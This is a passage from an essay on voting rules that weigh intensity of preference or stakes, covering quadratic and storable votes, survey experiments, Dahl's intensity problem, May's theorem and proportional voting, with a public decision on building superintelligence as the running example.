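Under other pricing rules, the votes people buy are no longer proportional to what they have at stake. If every vote cost the same, say 5 credits, a supporter in society A would buy none and an opponent would buy as many as the budget allowed. If *v* votes cost *v*³ credits, someone who cared twice as much would buy only 1.4 times as many votes. If each of the 40 opponents then had 2 units at stake instead of 5, their combined loss of 80 would still exceed the supporters' gain of 60, but they would lose the vote by about 57 to 60. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley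 and Weyl, 2018) proves that only a quadratic price ensures that the side with more at stake wins, whatever the pattern of preferences.

Lalley and Weyl's proof assumes that people vote on many small questions, so that a saved credit is always worth about the same. Superintelligence is a large question, and a mother who thinks it could kill her children will not save credits for a vote on bus lanes. The proof also assumes that the society considers its distribution of credits fair, and that all voters see the same chance of one more vote being decisive. If opponents think the result is already decided and supporters think it is close, opponents will buy too few votes for how much they care.

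Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop the assumption that an extra vote has the same chance of changing the result for every voter, and work out what rational voters would do. They find that the chance cannot be exactly equal for everyone, though in a large population it is nearly equal for almost everyone. The exception is that when one side has more at stake on average, a rare extremist on the other side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. A larger population is less likely to contain such a person, and the expected harm shrinks toward zero as the population grows.

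This stronger result assumes that each person's preference is an independent random draw from a distribution everyone knows. Fears about AI spread between coworkers and through the news, so they are hardly independent, and nobody yet knows how strongly the public feels about superintelligence. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), in *Who will vote quadratically?*, add that the core theory assumes everyone votes. A payroll clerk who stays home because she has never thought about superintelligence would cast no votes, however large her stakes.

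### Quadratic questions in surveys

Pollsters can use quadratic voting to measure opinion even when the vote decides nothing. In February 2016, Quarfoot and colleagues gave people 100 credits each to spend for or against ten policies, from background checks for gun buyers to a ban on most abortions. The company Collective Decision Engines designed the surveys, which randomly assigned people to one of three formats. An ordinary seven-step scale was completed by 1,095 people, while 1,048 used quadratic voting and 1,055 completed the scale and then used quadratic voting.

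People took more care when answering with credits than on the scale, revising their answers about five times on average, compared with once. One respondent gave strong answers on the scale for nearly every policy, but then spent all their credits on the minimum wage, taxing the wealthy and equal pay for women.

Quarfoot and colleagues tested whether votes were related to behavior by asking respondents which issues they would like more information about, with a view to taking action. On the ordinary scale, 42 percent of the strongest favorable answers came with a request for information. The quadratic votes divided these strong supporters more finely, since those who cast only three votes were less likely to want information than those who cast six or more. However, ticking a box to ask for information is very weak evidence of willingness to act.

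Cavaillé and colleagues ran a harder test in October 2018, asking 3,551 US citizens about ten policies. They randomly assigned people to answer on an ordinary scale, on the same scale followed by a question about personal importance, or by quadratic voting with 100 credits. Respondents were then entered in a lottery for $100 and could pledge part of any winnings to a group for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, the researchers invited some of them back and let them write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. These respondents could also reduce a gift to a fellow participant after hearing that this person had donated to groups supporting immigration and opposing gun control.

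If a measure captures how much people care about an issue, those with high scores should do more about it than those with low scores. The table shows how much larger this gap in behavior was with quadratic voting than with each alternative, in standard deviations of the behavior.

| Behavior | Gain over the ordinary scale | Gain over the scale plus importance |
|---|---|---|
| Pledging money on gun control | 0.59 | 0.38 |
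| Pledging money on immigration | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Writing about the minimum wage | 0.03 | About 0 |
| Writing about abortion | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Reducing the gift, in dollars | 0.46 | About 0 |
| Reducing the gift, as a share of it | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Quadratic answers predicted behavior better than the ordinary scale did, with a clear advantage on four of the six measures. The gain was negligible for letters about the minimum wage, and the estimate for the dollar reduction in the gift was too imprecise to show whether there was a gain. Compared with the scale plus an importance question, quadratic answers had a clear advantage only in predicting pledges on gun control. One extra question may therefore provide much of the benefit of quadratic voting. The extra question is also easier on respondents, since 6 percent dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1 percent in the other groups.

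Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that a rating scale plus a question about importance may be enough for less politicized issues, because fewer people exaggerate their views out of party loyalty. AI was probably such an issue in 2026, when half of Pew's respondents agreed with neither party about it. A pollster comparing supporters and opponents of superintelligence could reasonably start with this cheaper method.

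Quadratic answers may be more useful for finding out whether people with large stakes care more. On the ordinary scale, nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women, and women's and men's answers barely differed. In the quadratic version, people who cast more votes for equal pay were more likely to be women. Similarly, workers whose jobs AI threatens might answer like everyone else on a scale that ends at "strongly oppose" but spend far more credits.

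### Saving votes for what matters

Storable votes let people express intensity without any squaring. Casella (2005) designed the original scheme, described in *Storable votes*, with bodies such as the European Central Bank's council in mind. Each committee member receives one new vote per meeting and may save it, so a member who abstains today can cast two votes next time.

Casella starts with two members and two meetings. Each member knows how much today's decision matters to them but not how much the next one will. The best strategy is to vote today only if the decision matters at least as much as an average one, and otherwise to save the vote. If intensity is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the future counts as much as the present, the cutoff is 0.5. Each member then wins more often on decisions they care more about, and both can expect to do better than under ordinary voting.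 Casella found exceptions with more members, but the analysis suggests that gains are likely if there are enough voters, if they are not too polarized, or if they meet enough times.

The best strategy becomes hard to work out as the numbers grow, but people seem to manage without it. In the laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), subjects cast more votes when they cared more, though not exactly the theoretically optimal number. The group still gained almost as much as the theory predicted.

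Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tried both storable and quadratic votes on real political questions. They recruited 647 Californians online in May 2016 and asked them about four propositions being considered for that year's ballot, on bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure and public bonds. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance. To test storable votes, one group then received a bonus vote to add to any one proposition. The other group used a simplified quadratic system, in which a person could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2.

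Neither bonus votes nor quadratic votes changed any result. Even on immigration, where the ordinary vote in one group was 129 to 125, the same side won with bonus votes. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 for each system by repeatedly drawing people from their samples. On average across several assumptions about how people vote, a minority won at least one proposition in 35 percent of the simulations with bonus votes and 30 percent of those with quadratic votes.

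They scored the outcomes so that 0 was as good as tossing a coin and 100 meant that the side with more importance points always won. Both methods scored higher on average than majority rule did on the same sample, by 85 to 71 for bonus votes and 98 to 94 for quadratic votes. But in simulations that used the votes people had actually chosen, some minority victories made the outcome worse overall than majority rule would have. This happened in 28 percent of minority victories with bonus votes and 36 percent with quadratic votes. One likely reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. Forty percent of the quadratic group chose the single heavy vote, although their own importance points implied that only 24 percent should have.

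A single bonus vote also captures intensity only roughly. In society A, if all 40 opponents used theirs on superintelligence and no supporter did, the opponents would win 80 to 60. But suppose 20 people would lose 5 units each and 80 would gain 1 each. The 20 have more at stake in total (100 units against 80), but even with their bonus votes they could cast only 40 votes against 80. A minority smaller than a third can never win this way, however much it cares, if everyone else votes the other way.

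### One budget, many lives

These methods all compare how much a person cares about different issues, but they don't show whether one person cares more than another. In Casella and Sanchez's formula for quadratic voting, a rational voter with 100 credits casts 10 × *s*/*n* votes on superintelligence, where *s* is the importance of that question to the voter and *n* is the square root of the sum of the squared importances of all the questions on the list. A voter who cared a thousand times more about every question would cast the same votes.

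Suppose each opponent in society A has 5 units at stake on superintelligence and 12 in a vote on rents. Each supporter has 1 unit at stake on superintelligence and cares about nothing else on the list. For an opponent, *n* is 13, so each opponent casts 3.8 votes on superintelligence, while each supporter spends the whole budget on it and casts 10. Supporters win by 600 to about 154, although the opponents together have more than three times as much at stake on superintelligence. This is a serious weakness if the people AI harms most are also short of money, ill or worried about their homes, because they would have to spread their credits more thinly than comfortable people.

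Casella and Sanchez note that the problem disappears if voters' totals across all questions are similar, which is more likely when there are a great many questions. One could also decide that each person's concerns should add up to the same total, but that is a moral choice about how to compare people's feelings, which survey data can't settle.

The budget of 100 credits also limits how much intensity can count, because nobody can cast more than ten votes on one question. For every 100 Americans, the 5 who back fast, unregulated development could cast at most 50 votes. They would lose to the 64 who oppose building superintelligence without proof of safety, even if each opponent cast only one vote. If everyone thought superintelligence mattered far more than anything else on the list, everyone would cast ten votes on it and the result would be the same as a head count.

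Results also depend on what else is on the list. People have fewer credits left for superintelligence if the list includes rents, wages and health care than if it includes daylight saving time. Dividing a subject into several questions changes the tally too. Someone who cares only about AI can cast ten votes on a single AI question, but only 5.8 each on separate questions about data centers, jobs and superintelligence. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence how intense a minority looks. Cavaillé and colleagues consider the choice of list a possible strength, because it makes researchers decide which trade-offs people really face, but they warn that it makes results from different surveys hard to compare.

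### Organized groups and real money

Each extra vote a person casts on an issue takes more credits than the last, so a group can cast the same number of votes with fewer credits by spreading them among its members. An opponent of superintelligence who wants ten votes must spend 100 credits. If she casts one vote and persuades nine friends who don't care about the issue to cast one each, the ten of them spend only 10 credits. A union could organize this among its members, and an AI company could ask thousands of employees to do it. The tally would then partly measure how well each side was organized. In *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl cite approximate calculations by Weyl in which quadratic voting rarely did much worse than the ideal, even with collusion and voters who are not perfectly rational. They still say that high-stakes political use is "not advisable" before more experiments on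 a smaller scale, and few political decisions have higher stakes than whether to build superintelligence.

Early versions of quadratic voting used real money. A dollar means much less to a billionaire than to a bookkeeper, so using the same unit for everyone doesn't make their preferences comparable. Because the number of votes is the square root of the dollars spent, a person willing to spend $100 could buy 10 votes, and one willing to spend $1 million could buy 1,000, a hundred times as many. The owners of AI companies could buy far more votes on superintelligence than the workers it might replace. Lalley and Weyl prefer equal budgets of credits because they prevent this, but a credit also has a different value to each person, depending on what else that person needs it for.

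## Should strength of feeling count in a majority decision?

Even a perfect measure of how much people care would leave open whether a decision should depend on it. Robert Dahl raised this question in *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, first published in 1956 and later expanded (Dahl, 2006). Democracy rests on political equality, which seems to call for majority rule, yet few people would accept everything a majority might do to a minority. The book's fourth chapter considers the case where one side cares much more than the other.

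### Dahl's intensity problem

Dahl asked how well democracy copes with different distributions of opinion on a policy, where opinion runs from passionate support through indifference to passionate opposition. If most people hold similar views, the distribution has a single peak, and a majority can accept a policy near it. If there are two equal peaks at opposite ends, each half of the public strongly wants a policy that the other half finds intolerable. Dahl thought democracy was incompatible with that distribution. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book, gives the American Civil War as the example.

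Dahl spent longer on the case of an apathetic majority facing an intense minority, where a vote gives a clear result but perhaps not the right one. In a passage quoted in Kendall and Carey's *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968), he wrote that someone who finds majority rule reasonable when both sides care equally might find it intolerable when a bare majority has only a slight preference and the minority a very strong one. He added that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation."

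Dahl argued that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the problem of protecting intense minorities. He included the courts' power to strike down laws and the Senate's two seats for every state, which Americans often suppose already protect such minorities. In Society A, 60 people gain 1 unit each from superintelligence and 40 lose 5 each. Extra seats for small states help the 40 only if they happen to live in small states, and a court can help them only if building superintelligence violates a right they already have. Both devices would work just as well for 40 people who were mildly irritated, because neither depends on how much people care. To protect only intense minorities, a constitution would need an official to identify them, and Dahl was unsure what that official could base the judgment on.

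He looked for protection in society instead. He thought that most citizens and politicians share basic values, and that this agreement removes the worst options before anyone votes. *Polyarchy & Participation* (Krouse, 1982) explains that organized minorities then bargain over the remaining options while most people pay no attention.

Neither protection is likely to cover superintelligence. The options with some public support range from a permanent ban to unregulated development, so shared values have ruled out very little. Hyland (1995), in *Democratic Theory*, argues that bargaining helps a group with a fundamental interest at stake only if its members notice the threat, come to feel strongly about it, organize, and then succeed. Bargaining therefore does not help the payroll clerk who has never thought about AI and so has not noticed the threat.

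### Two couples after dinner

Kendall and Carey begin with a much smaller group. The Smiths and the Joneses are having coffee after dinner, and they can play bridge, go to a movie, listen to chamber music on the radio, or sit and chat. Three of them have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith very strongly wants to chat, because he is too tired for cards or a movie and listened to chamber music all afternoon while he worked.

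According to Kendall and Carey, some theorists think the group should clearly chat, even if the other three would all rather play bridge, because that is both fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel. Kendall and Carey themselves rely mostly on the second reason. They deny that intense preferences should win "just because they are intense." They argue instead that a group needs its members' cooperation after the decision. A government that keeps overriding people who care enormously will lose more of that cooperation than it has to, so it will become less stable and get less done.

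This leads them to a different view of what constitutions can do. They complain that Dahl gave no ethical reason for dropping majority rule when the minority is intense, and appealed to stability instead. They think the most a well-designed political system can do is help each side predict correctly how the other will react. They have little hope that voters, who can hardly express even their own preferences in an election, will manage this, but more hope for legislators, who spend years learning what different groups will put up with.

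They give the American system "an A+", or very nearly, for their hardest case, the Civil War, because leaders such as Senator John C. Calhoun saw the break coming. This is an odd success, since foresight did not prevent the war and leaders mostly foresaw the reactions of people who could threaten to withdraw. Slaveholders could threaten to leave the Union. The people they enslaved had far more at stake but no votes, so legislators could ignore how they would react. A government that applied the same test to superintelligence would worry more about a company that could move its laboratories abroad than about clerks who would lose their jobs without protest.

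So Kendall and Carey explain why a prudent government would pay attention to strong feeling. They don't show that it owes anything to the people who have it. The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. Collective decisions should serve people's interests.
2. The intensity of a person's preference shows how large that person's interest is.
3. It is possible to compare the sizes of different people's interests.
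4. A decision rule can use this comparison without rewarding people who exaggerate.

If all four are true, a head count leaves out relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that majority rule produces the greatest total benefit when everyone has the same amount at stake. When stakes differ, giving each person votes in proportion to their stake produces the greatest total benefit.

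### Wanting something and believing it

When a town chooses a color for its buses, it makes sense to ask how much residents like green, but the strength of their feelings is irrelevant to whether a bridge will hold. *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988), by the political theorist Peter Jones, draws this distinction between wants and judgments and questions whether intensity is relevant to judgments. It also raises a difficulty for pressure groups, vote trading and systems that let people spread points across issues, because they all respond to strength of feeling, whether it comes from an intense want or a strong belief.

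Much of the disagreement over superintelligence concerns beliefs about what will happen. A mother who thinks it will kill her children and a father who thinks it will cure his son both want their children to live.

Treating such beliefs as wants can give a total that is wrong whichever side is right. Suppose superintelligence would benefit each of 100 people by 1 unit, but a disaster would harm each of them by 60. Sixty people think a disaster is impossible, so each expects to gain 1. The other 40 put the chance at one in ten, so each expects to lose 5 (a gain of 1, minus a tenth of 60). These are the same figures as in society A, so they again add up to −140. But if the 40 are right about the risk, all 100 people can expect to lose 5 units, and the total should be −500. If the 60 are right, it should be +100.

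The figure of −140 is correct only if the chance of disaster is 4 percent, the average of the 100 guesses. Adding up feelings has become a poll on a question of fact, in which certainty gives a person more influence. One person who was sure of disaster would contribute −59, enough to cancel 59 of the supporters.

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. If each is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 3 voters is right 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. How strongly the voters feel does not affect these figures. But if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is less reliable than a single voter, and large numbers help much less if voters copy their opinions from a few leaders. Few people have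 any basis for judging whether superintelligence would be safe, so the Statement sensibly leaves that question to a consensus of scientists.

That still leaves something for the public to decide. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, people would still differ over whether they wanted to give up work they enjoy or live alongside machines that outthink them. The first premise applies to these wants. It applies less clearly to a religious leader's belief that building superintelligence is wrong, because holding a moral belief fiercely doesn't make it more likely to be true.

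### What "intensity" refers to

"Intensity" can mean several things, an ambiguity the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor discussed in their 1969 article "Some Ambiguities in the Concept of 'Intensity'". It can mean how upset a person would be to lose. It can mean how much they want this outcome compared with everything else they want, which is roughly what a fixed budget of votes measures. Or it can mean what they would do about it, which is what researchers observe when they count donations and letters to senators.

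People's conduct doesn't always show how strongly they feel. Kendall and Carey describe a man with a month's pay in his pocket who wishes above everything to disappear and start his life again, yet goes home to his wife and five children out of a sense of duty. He has an intense preference for leaving if we judge by his feelings, but he prefers to stay if we judge by his conduct. Similarly, one opponent of superintelligence might be in despair but accept a lawful decision without protest, while another who is much less troubled enjoys protesting and chains himself to a data center. A measure based on behavior would wrongly rank the second opponent's feelings as stronger.

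None of these is the same as how much a person has at stake, either. The payroll clerk has a lot at stake but no feelings about it, while the furious retiree has little to lose. The usual reply is that people's preferences are the best evidence of what they have at stake, because people generally know their own lives better than anyone else does. That is convincing for Mr. Smith, who knows that he is tired, but less so for superintelligence, which nobody has lived with. Some philosophers therefore prefer to give weight to stakes directly, whatever people feel.

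### Comparing one person with another

The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning." On this view, we can say that a worker would rather keep her job than have cheaper services, and perhaps how strongly, on her own scale. But the units of her scale are arbitrary, and we have no way to convert them into anyone else's.

If Arrow was right, the totals for society A are meaningless. We could record each opponent's loss as 0.5 instead of 5 without losing any information about how that person ranks the outcomes or the relative sizes of the gaps between them. This is like changing from inches to feet. But the total would then be 60 − 20 = +40, which favors building. Adding gains and losses makes sense only if everyone's units are the same size. It doesn't require knowing who is happier overall, since only the changes enter the sum.

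Every day, most people compare how strongly others feel. Anyone at the dinner table could see that Mr. Smith cared more than his wife did. In a reply to Dahl's book, Douglas N. Morgan of Northwestern University called Dahl's perplexity over the grounds for judging intensity "peculiar." Refusing all such comparisons also causes a problem. Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy five modest conditions at once. When the task is to combine people's welfare, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this impossibility to the lack of comparisons between people.

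Choosing the common unit is harder. One proposal is to stretch everyone's scale to the same length, with 0 for the worst outcome they can imagine and 1 for the best. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that this may be possible but isn't attractive, because some people's hopes cost much more to satisfy than others'. It would treat someone content with cheap food as no better off, when fed, than someone satisfied only by caviar. With superintelligence, a clerk's loss of a secure job might count the same as an investor's disappointment at not living for a thousand years, if the job and the long life were each most of what that person had hoped for.

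Still, a rough comparison is sometimes enough. In society A, the opponents have more at stake in total as long as each loses more than 1.5 times what each supporter gains. Losing a livelihood is worse than missing a discount by more than that, whether the true figure is 4 or 6. A rough comparison can't settle close cases, or cases like the investor's, where people disagree about whether the loss should count at all.

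### Paying people to sound desperate

If strong feelings earned extra votes, people would have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose that in society A the 40 opponents honestly report a loss of 5 units each, while the 60 supporters claim a gain of 5 instead of 1. The total becomes 300 − 200 = +100, and a project that would have failed on honest reports goes ahead. People can also exaggerate without lying to a pollster. *Intensity of Preference Under Representative Government* (Usher, 1987) presents an economic model of elections in which minorities can win by organizing to act as though they cared intensely.

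The best way to count strength of feeling is to make voters give something up when they claim a strong preference, as quadratic voting does. *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) proposed a simpler version, in which each voter gets a single bonus vote to use on the issue they choose. Casella and Sanchez later tried this out in California. Everyone has the same total voting power, so the scheme gives weight to intense preferences without favoring anyone in advance.

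But a voter can give something up only if there is something else on the ballot. In a referendum on superintelligence alone, everyone would use the bonus vote on it, and the result would be the same as a head count. Usher similarly argues that in ordinary voting, intensity has no effect if each issue goes to a separate referendum, and matters only when parties combine issues in their platforms.

### The majority that weighting would require

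If all four premises hold well enough, solving the earlier intense-minority formula for *s*, the share in favor, gives the support a project needs. Let *G* be supporters' average gain and *L* opponents' average loss.

The project does more good than harm only if *sG* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L*, which means that

*s* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

| Loss per opponent for each unit a supporter gains | Share that must be in favor |
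|---|---|
| 0.2 (society B) | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 (society A) | 83% |
| 19 | 95% |

Readers can use the table to judge any fixed supermajority rule. On this reasoning, a two-thirds rule is right when each opponent loses twice as much as each supporter gains. If each opponent loses five times as much, the rule is too weak, and if both have the same at stake, it blocks projects that would do more good than harm.

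People who fear superintelligence may like that the formula requires 83 percent support in society A, but the same formula would allow society B to build it with the support of only 17 people in 100. Those 17 would gain 5 units each, and their total gain of 85 would exceed the total loss of 83 for the other 83 people, who would lose 1 unit each.

The low threshold could also arise in practice. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 5 percent of Americans backed fast, unregulated development. Even if everyone else opposed it, the formula would allow it as long as each supporter gained more than 19 times what each opponent lost. Two people who accept the formula could still reach opposite answers. Someone who expects superintelligence to end disease and aging may well believe the gains would be that large, while someone who expects it to cause human extinction will put *L* so high that no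 majority is large enough.

Even moderate uncertainty about the loss can change the required share a lot. If the true loss in society A could be anywhere from half to double the estimate of 5, the required share could be anywhere from 71 to 91 percent.

### The case for equal votes

The best-known formal argument for counting everyone equally is a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considers a group choosing between two options. Record each person as +1 if they prefer the first option, −1 if they prefer the second and 0 if they are indifferent. A decision rule turns any such list into a result, which is +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. May proved that simple majority rule satisfies four conditions and that no other rule does:

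- *Decisiveness*: the rule gives exactly one result for every possible list.
- *Anonymity*: if people trade places on the list, the result stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if an option is winning or tied, and one person moves toward it while nobody else changes, that option wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers on each side matter. If the sides are equal and everyone switches, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. Neutrality means that the switch must also reverse the result, so the result must be a tie. By positive responsiveness, one more supporter for either option breaks the tie in that option's favor, and further supporters keep it ahead.

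Every other rule breaks at least one condition. Hansen (2009), in slides also titled *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, has two examples. Giving one person a double vote breaks anonymity, and requiring two-thirds support for one of the options breaks neutrality. The Statement also breaks neutrality, since it makes prohibition the default. That may be justified, as the presumption of innocence is in a criminal trial, but it means the signatories are not asking for simple majority rule.

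The votes in May's theorem record only which side each person is on, so the theorem does not show that a decision should ignore intensity. If people could instead report any number, from a large loss to a large gain, a rule that added up the numbers would still treat people alike, treat the options alike and respond to every change. The theorem is a good reason to use majority rule when we know only which side each person is on.

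A moral argument is still needed, and the obvious candidate is equal respect. Hyland's *Majority rule* starts from the idea that people have equal worth, so their interests deserve equal weight. Ideally everyone would be satisfied, and when that is impossible, satisfying the majority comes closer to that ideal than satisfying the minority. But giving the same weight to equal interests means giving more weight to larger ones. The 40 in society A could use this principle to argue for extra votes.

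Equal respect is a stronger reason for equal votes if a vote is a share of authority rather than a measure of someone's interests. Dahl moved toward this view late in life. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019) quotes him as writing that majority rule "is justified only as a means of achieving political equality." On this view, if a passionate neighbor gets five votes and a calm one gets one, the calm neighbor has only a fifth as much say over a future they will both live in. She might reasonably resent that, even if the other neighbor does care five times as much.

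Weighting votes by strength of feeling also gives fanatics more influence. If society A gained one enthusiast whose longing for superintelligence amounted to 150 units, the total would rise from −140 to +10, and 40 people would lose their livelihoods because of him. He need not be exaggerating, so charging people to register stronger feelings would help only if it also limited how much he could spend. A cap on each person's weight would stop him, but it would not stop a movement of people like him, and someone would have to justify the level of the cap. Leaders on both sides would also have a reason to make their followers as frightened or as hopeful as possible. A machine-learning researcher who had studied both sides and found them almost balanced would have almost no vote.

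Henry Mayo, in a 1960 textbook that Kendall and Carey quote, considered whether it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm bare majority to overrule passionate dissenters. He conceded that "in such artificial terms the answer is yes." According to Kendall and Carey, he added only that such a situation would not arise, except possibly with "alienated or permanent" minorities.

A better defense of equal votes is that they work out fairly over time. According to the Rae-Taylor theorem, majority rule gives each person the best expected result if people choose the voting rule before they know which side they will be on, each is equally likely to be on either side, and everyone always has the same amount at stake. Something like this may hold over many ordinary decisions, because a person who loses on an issue she cares about this year may win on another next year. Hyland points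 out that this defense fails for permanent minorities, who never win despite their equal chance of winning.

The argument that losers will get their turn in a later vote also applies poorly to superintelligence, because there may be no later vote if building it is irreversible. Equal respect is a good reason not to give extra weight to people merely for feeling strongly, but it is a weaker reason to deny extra weight to 40 people who can show that they would lose their livelihoods for good.

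### Longer talks, equal votes

A middle position is that strong feeling obliges the majority to listen longer and look for a better option, but everyone still has one vote at the end. This allows for the fact that strong feeling can come from beliefs as well as wants. If 40 people in 100 are desperate to stop something, they may know about a harm that the others have missed, and the group can find out by discussing it. Extra votes would give the 40 more power without anyone learning why they were upset.

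Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, defends democracy as open discussion that aims at an agreed judgment, in which a group might vary its decision rule to suit the issue. He argues that discussion tends to make preferences "single-peaked," a term he uses differently from Dahl. People come to see the options along one line, such as permanent ban, ban until proven safe, licensed development and no regulation, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. A majority then prefers the middle voter's favorite to every alternative. This prevents cycles in which every option loses a majority vote to some other option, but it doesn't protect an intense minority, since the middle voter may care little about the issue and favor something that ruins that minority.

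Bargaining helps them more. In society B, the 40 supporters could pay each of the 60 opponents 1.5 units to agree to building. Each supporter would pay 2.25 units and still gain 2.75, while each opponent would end up 0.5 ahead. In society A, the 40 opponents could pay each of the 60 supporters the same amount to give up the project, losing 2.25 units each instead of 5. Both societies would reach the result with the larger total without giving anyone an extra vote.

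But in society A this means that workers pay customers for permission to keep their jobs. It also assumes that the losers have something to pay with, and that payment can make up for the gains and losses at stake. Payment can make up for going without cheap services, and perhaps for a lost salary, but it can't compensate people who die in a disaster.

The political scientist Ian Shapiro raises a more general objection in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*. He argues that people with intense preferences and plenty of resources can easily hijack institutions meant for deliberation and use their position to bargain for what they want. AI companies fit this description better than displaced workers do.

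Even honest deliberation takes time, and delay helps whichever side prefers things as they are. In society B, some of the 40 people with curable illnesses would die during the deliberation, even if the majority listened to them sympathetically. Under the Statement, the prohibition would stay in place while the talks continued, so a duty to keep talking would help opponents of superintelligence far more than supporters unless it had a deadline.

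## Should power follow stakes instead of feelings?

Another way to give some people more votes is to go by their stakes, regardless of how strongly they feel. If a town wants to build a road through a woman's kitchen, she should have more say than people across town, even if she is too placid to complain much.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey set out the proportionality principle, under which power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, not to how strongly they feel about it. The relevant interests include everything that makes a person's life go well, such as health, freedom and money.

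In society A, the principle gives one vote to each of the 60 people who would gain 1 unit and five votes to each of the 40 who would lose 5 units. Building loses by 200 votes to 60, as it did under quadratic voting. But under this principle somebody has to assess the stakes beforehand, instead of letting voters decide how much to spend.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still useful when an assessor already knows the stakes, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to people, not which outcome they want. An assessor can see that a new bus route matters a great deal to the people who live along it without knowing whether they want it.

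Ordinary majority rule is the special case of voting by stakes in which everyone has the same amount at stake. If each person has *w* votes, an option wins when *w* times its supporters is greater than *w* times its opponents, and the *w* cancels out. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think stakes in a general election are close enough to equal for this to be fair. Weighting votes by unequal stakes breaks May's condition of anonymity, since the result can change if two people swap votes. But unequal voting is already common. Foreigners usually can't vote in national elections, a town decides about its own streets, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares.

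Defenders of equal votes usually appeal to equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that when stakes are very unequal, it is disrespectful to make the woman with the kitchen submit to people who will hardly notice the road.

Votes in proportion to people's stakes can also give them more control over their own lives. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) gives an example in which three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who favors it, while the other two are mildly against it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If the person with the most at stake has more than half the votes each time, all three pass, and everyone gets what matters most to them.

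Brighouse and Fleurbaey's remaining argument is mathematical. Let *I*(*x*) be how well a person's life would go under option *x*. In a choice between *x* and *y*, her number of votes is the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). The function *f* can give priority to people who are badly off by rising more slowly as lives get better. If *f* is the square root, a clerk who falls from 25 to 16 has the same stake as a company founder who falls from 10,000 to 9,801, since 5 − 4 and 100 − 99 both equal 1. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the votes for *x* equal the total gains from choosing it, measured by *f*, and the votes against equal the total losses. So the option with the higher total of *f* always wins.

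Weighting votes by stakes also prevents the cycles that can occur with equal votes. Suppose three people must choose between a ban on superintelligence, licensed development and no regulation. One of them, the founder of a small AI company, would do best without regulation, but would prefer a ban to licensing that reserved the market for a few large companies.

| How well each person would fare | Ban | Licensing | No regulation |
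|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Patient hoping for a cure | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Founder | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 4 |

If each person has one vote, a ban beats licensing, licensing beats no regulation, and no regulation beats a ban, each time by two to one. If votes are in proportion to stakes (leaving out *f*), licensing beats a ban by 3 to 2 and no regulation by 10 to 2. A person's stake depends on which two options they are choosing between, so the clerk has one vote when the choice is between licensing and a ban, and nine when it is between licensing and no regulation.

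The all-affected principle is the simpler idea that people should be able to influence any collective decision that affects them (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). It addresses who should have a say, but not how much. The political theorist Robert Goodin examined it in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, which a blogger summarized in 2021. Goodin argued that the principle can't cover only the people a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes. It has to include everyone the decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. This is easier to accept if people with tiny stakes have only a tiny share of the votes.

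### Four people

Suppose superintelligence would affect only jobs. One voting rule gives five votes to each person who feels strongly about it, and another gives five to each person with a large stake in it. Everyone else gets one vote.

| Person | Votes by feeling | Votes by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper, afraid of losing her job | 5 | 5 |
| Payroll clerk who has never thought about AI | 1 | 5 |
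| Comfortable retiree, furious about AI | 5 | 1 |
| Comfortable retiree who ignores the news | 1 | 1 |

The bookkeeper and the retiree who ignores the news each get the same number of votes under either rule, but the other two do not. The furious retiree outvotes the payroll clerk by five to one if votes depend on feelings, and that ratio is reversed if they depend on stakes.

Stakes seem the better guide, because the clerk needs her job to pay the rent whether or not she has read about AI. The retiree may object that his anger comes from a moral belief and has nothing to do with his own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let him vote on that belief and try to persuade others. Their principle limits formal power, such as votes and vetoes, but not the influence people gain by giving reasons that others accept on reflection.

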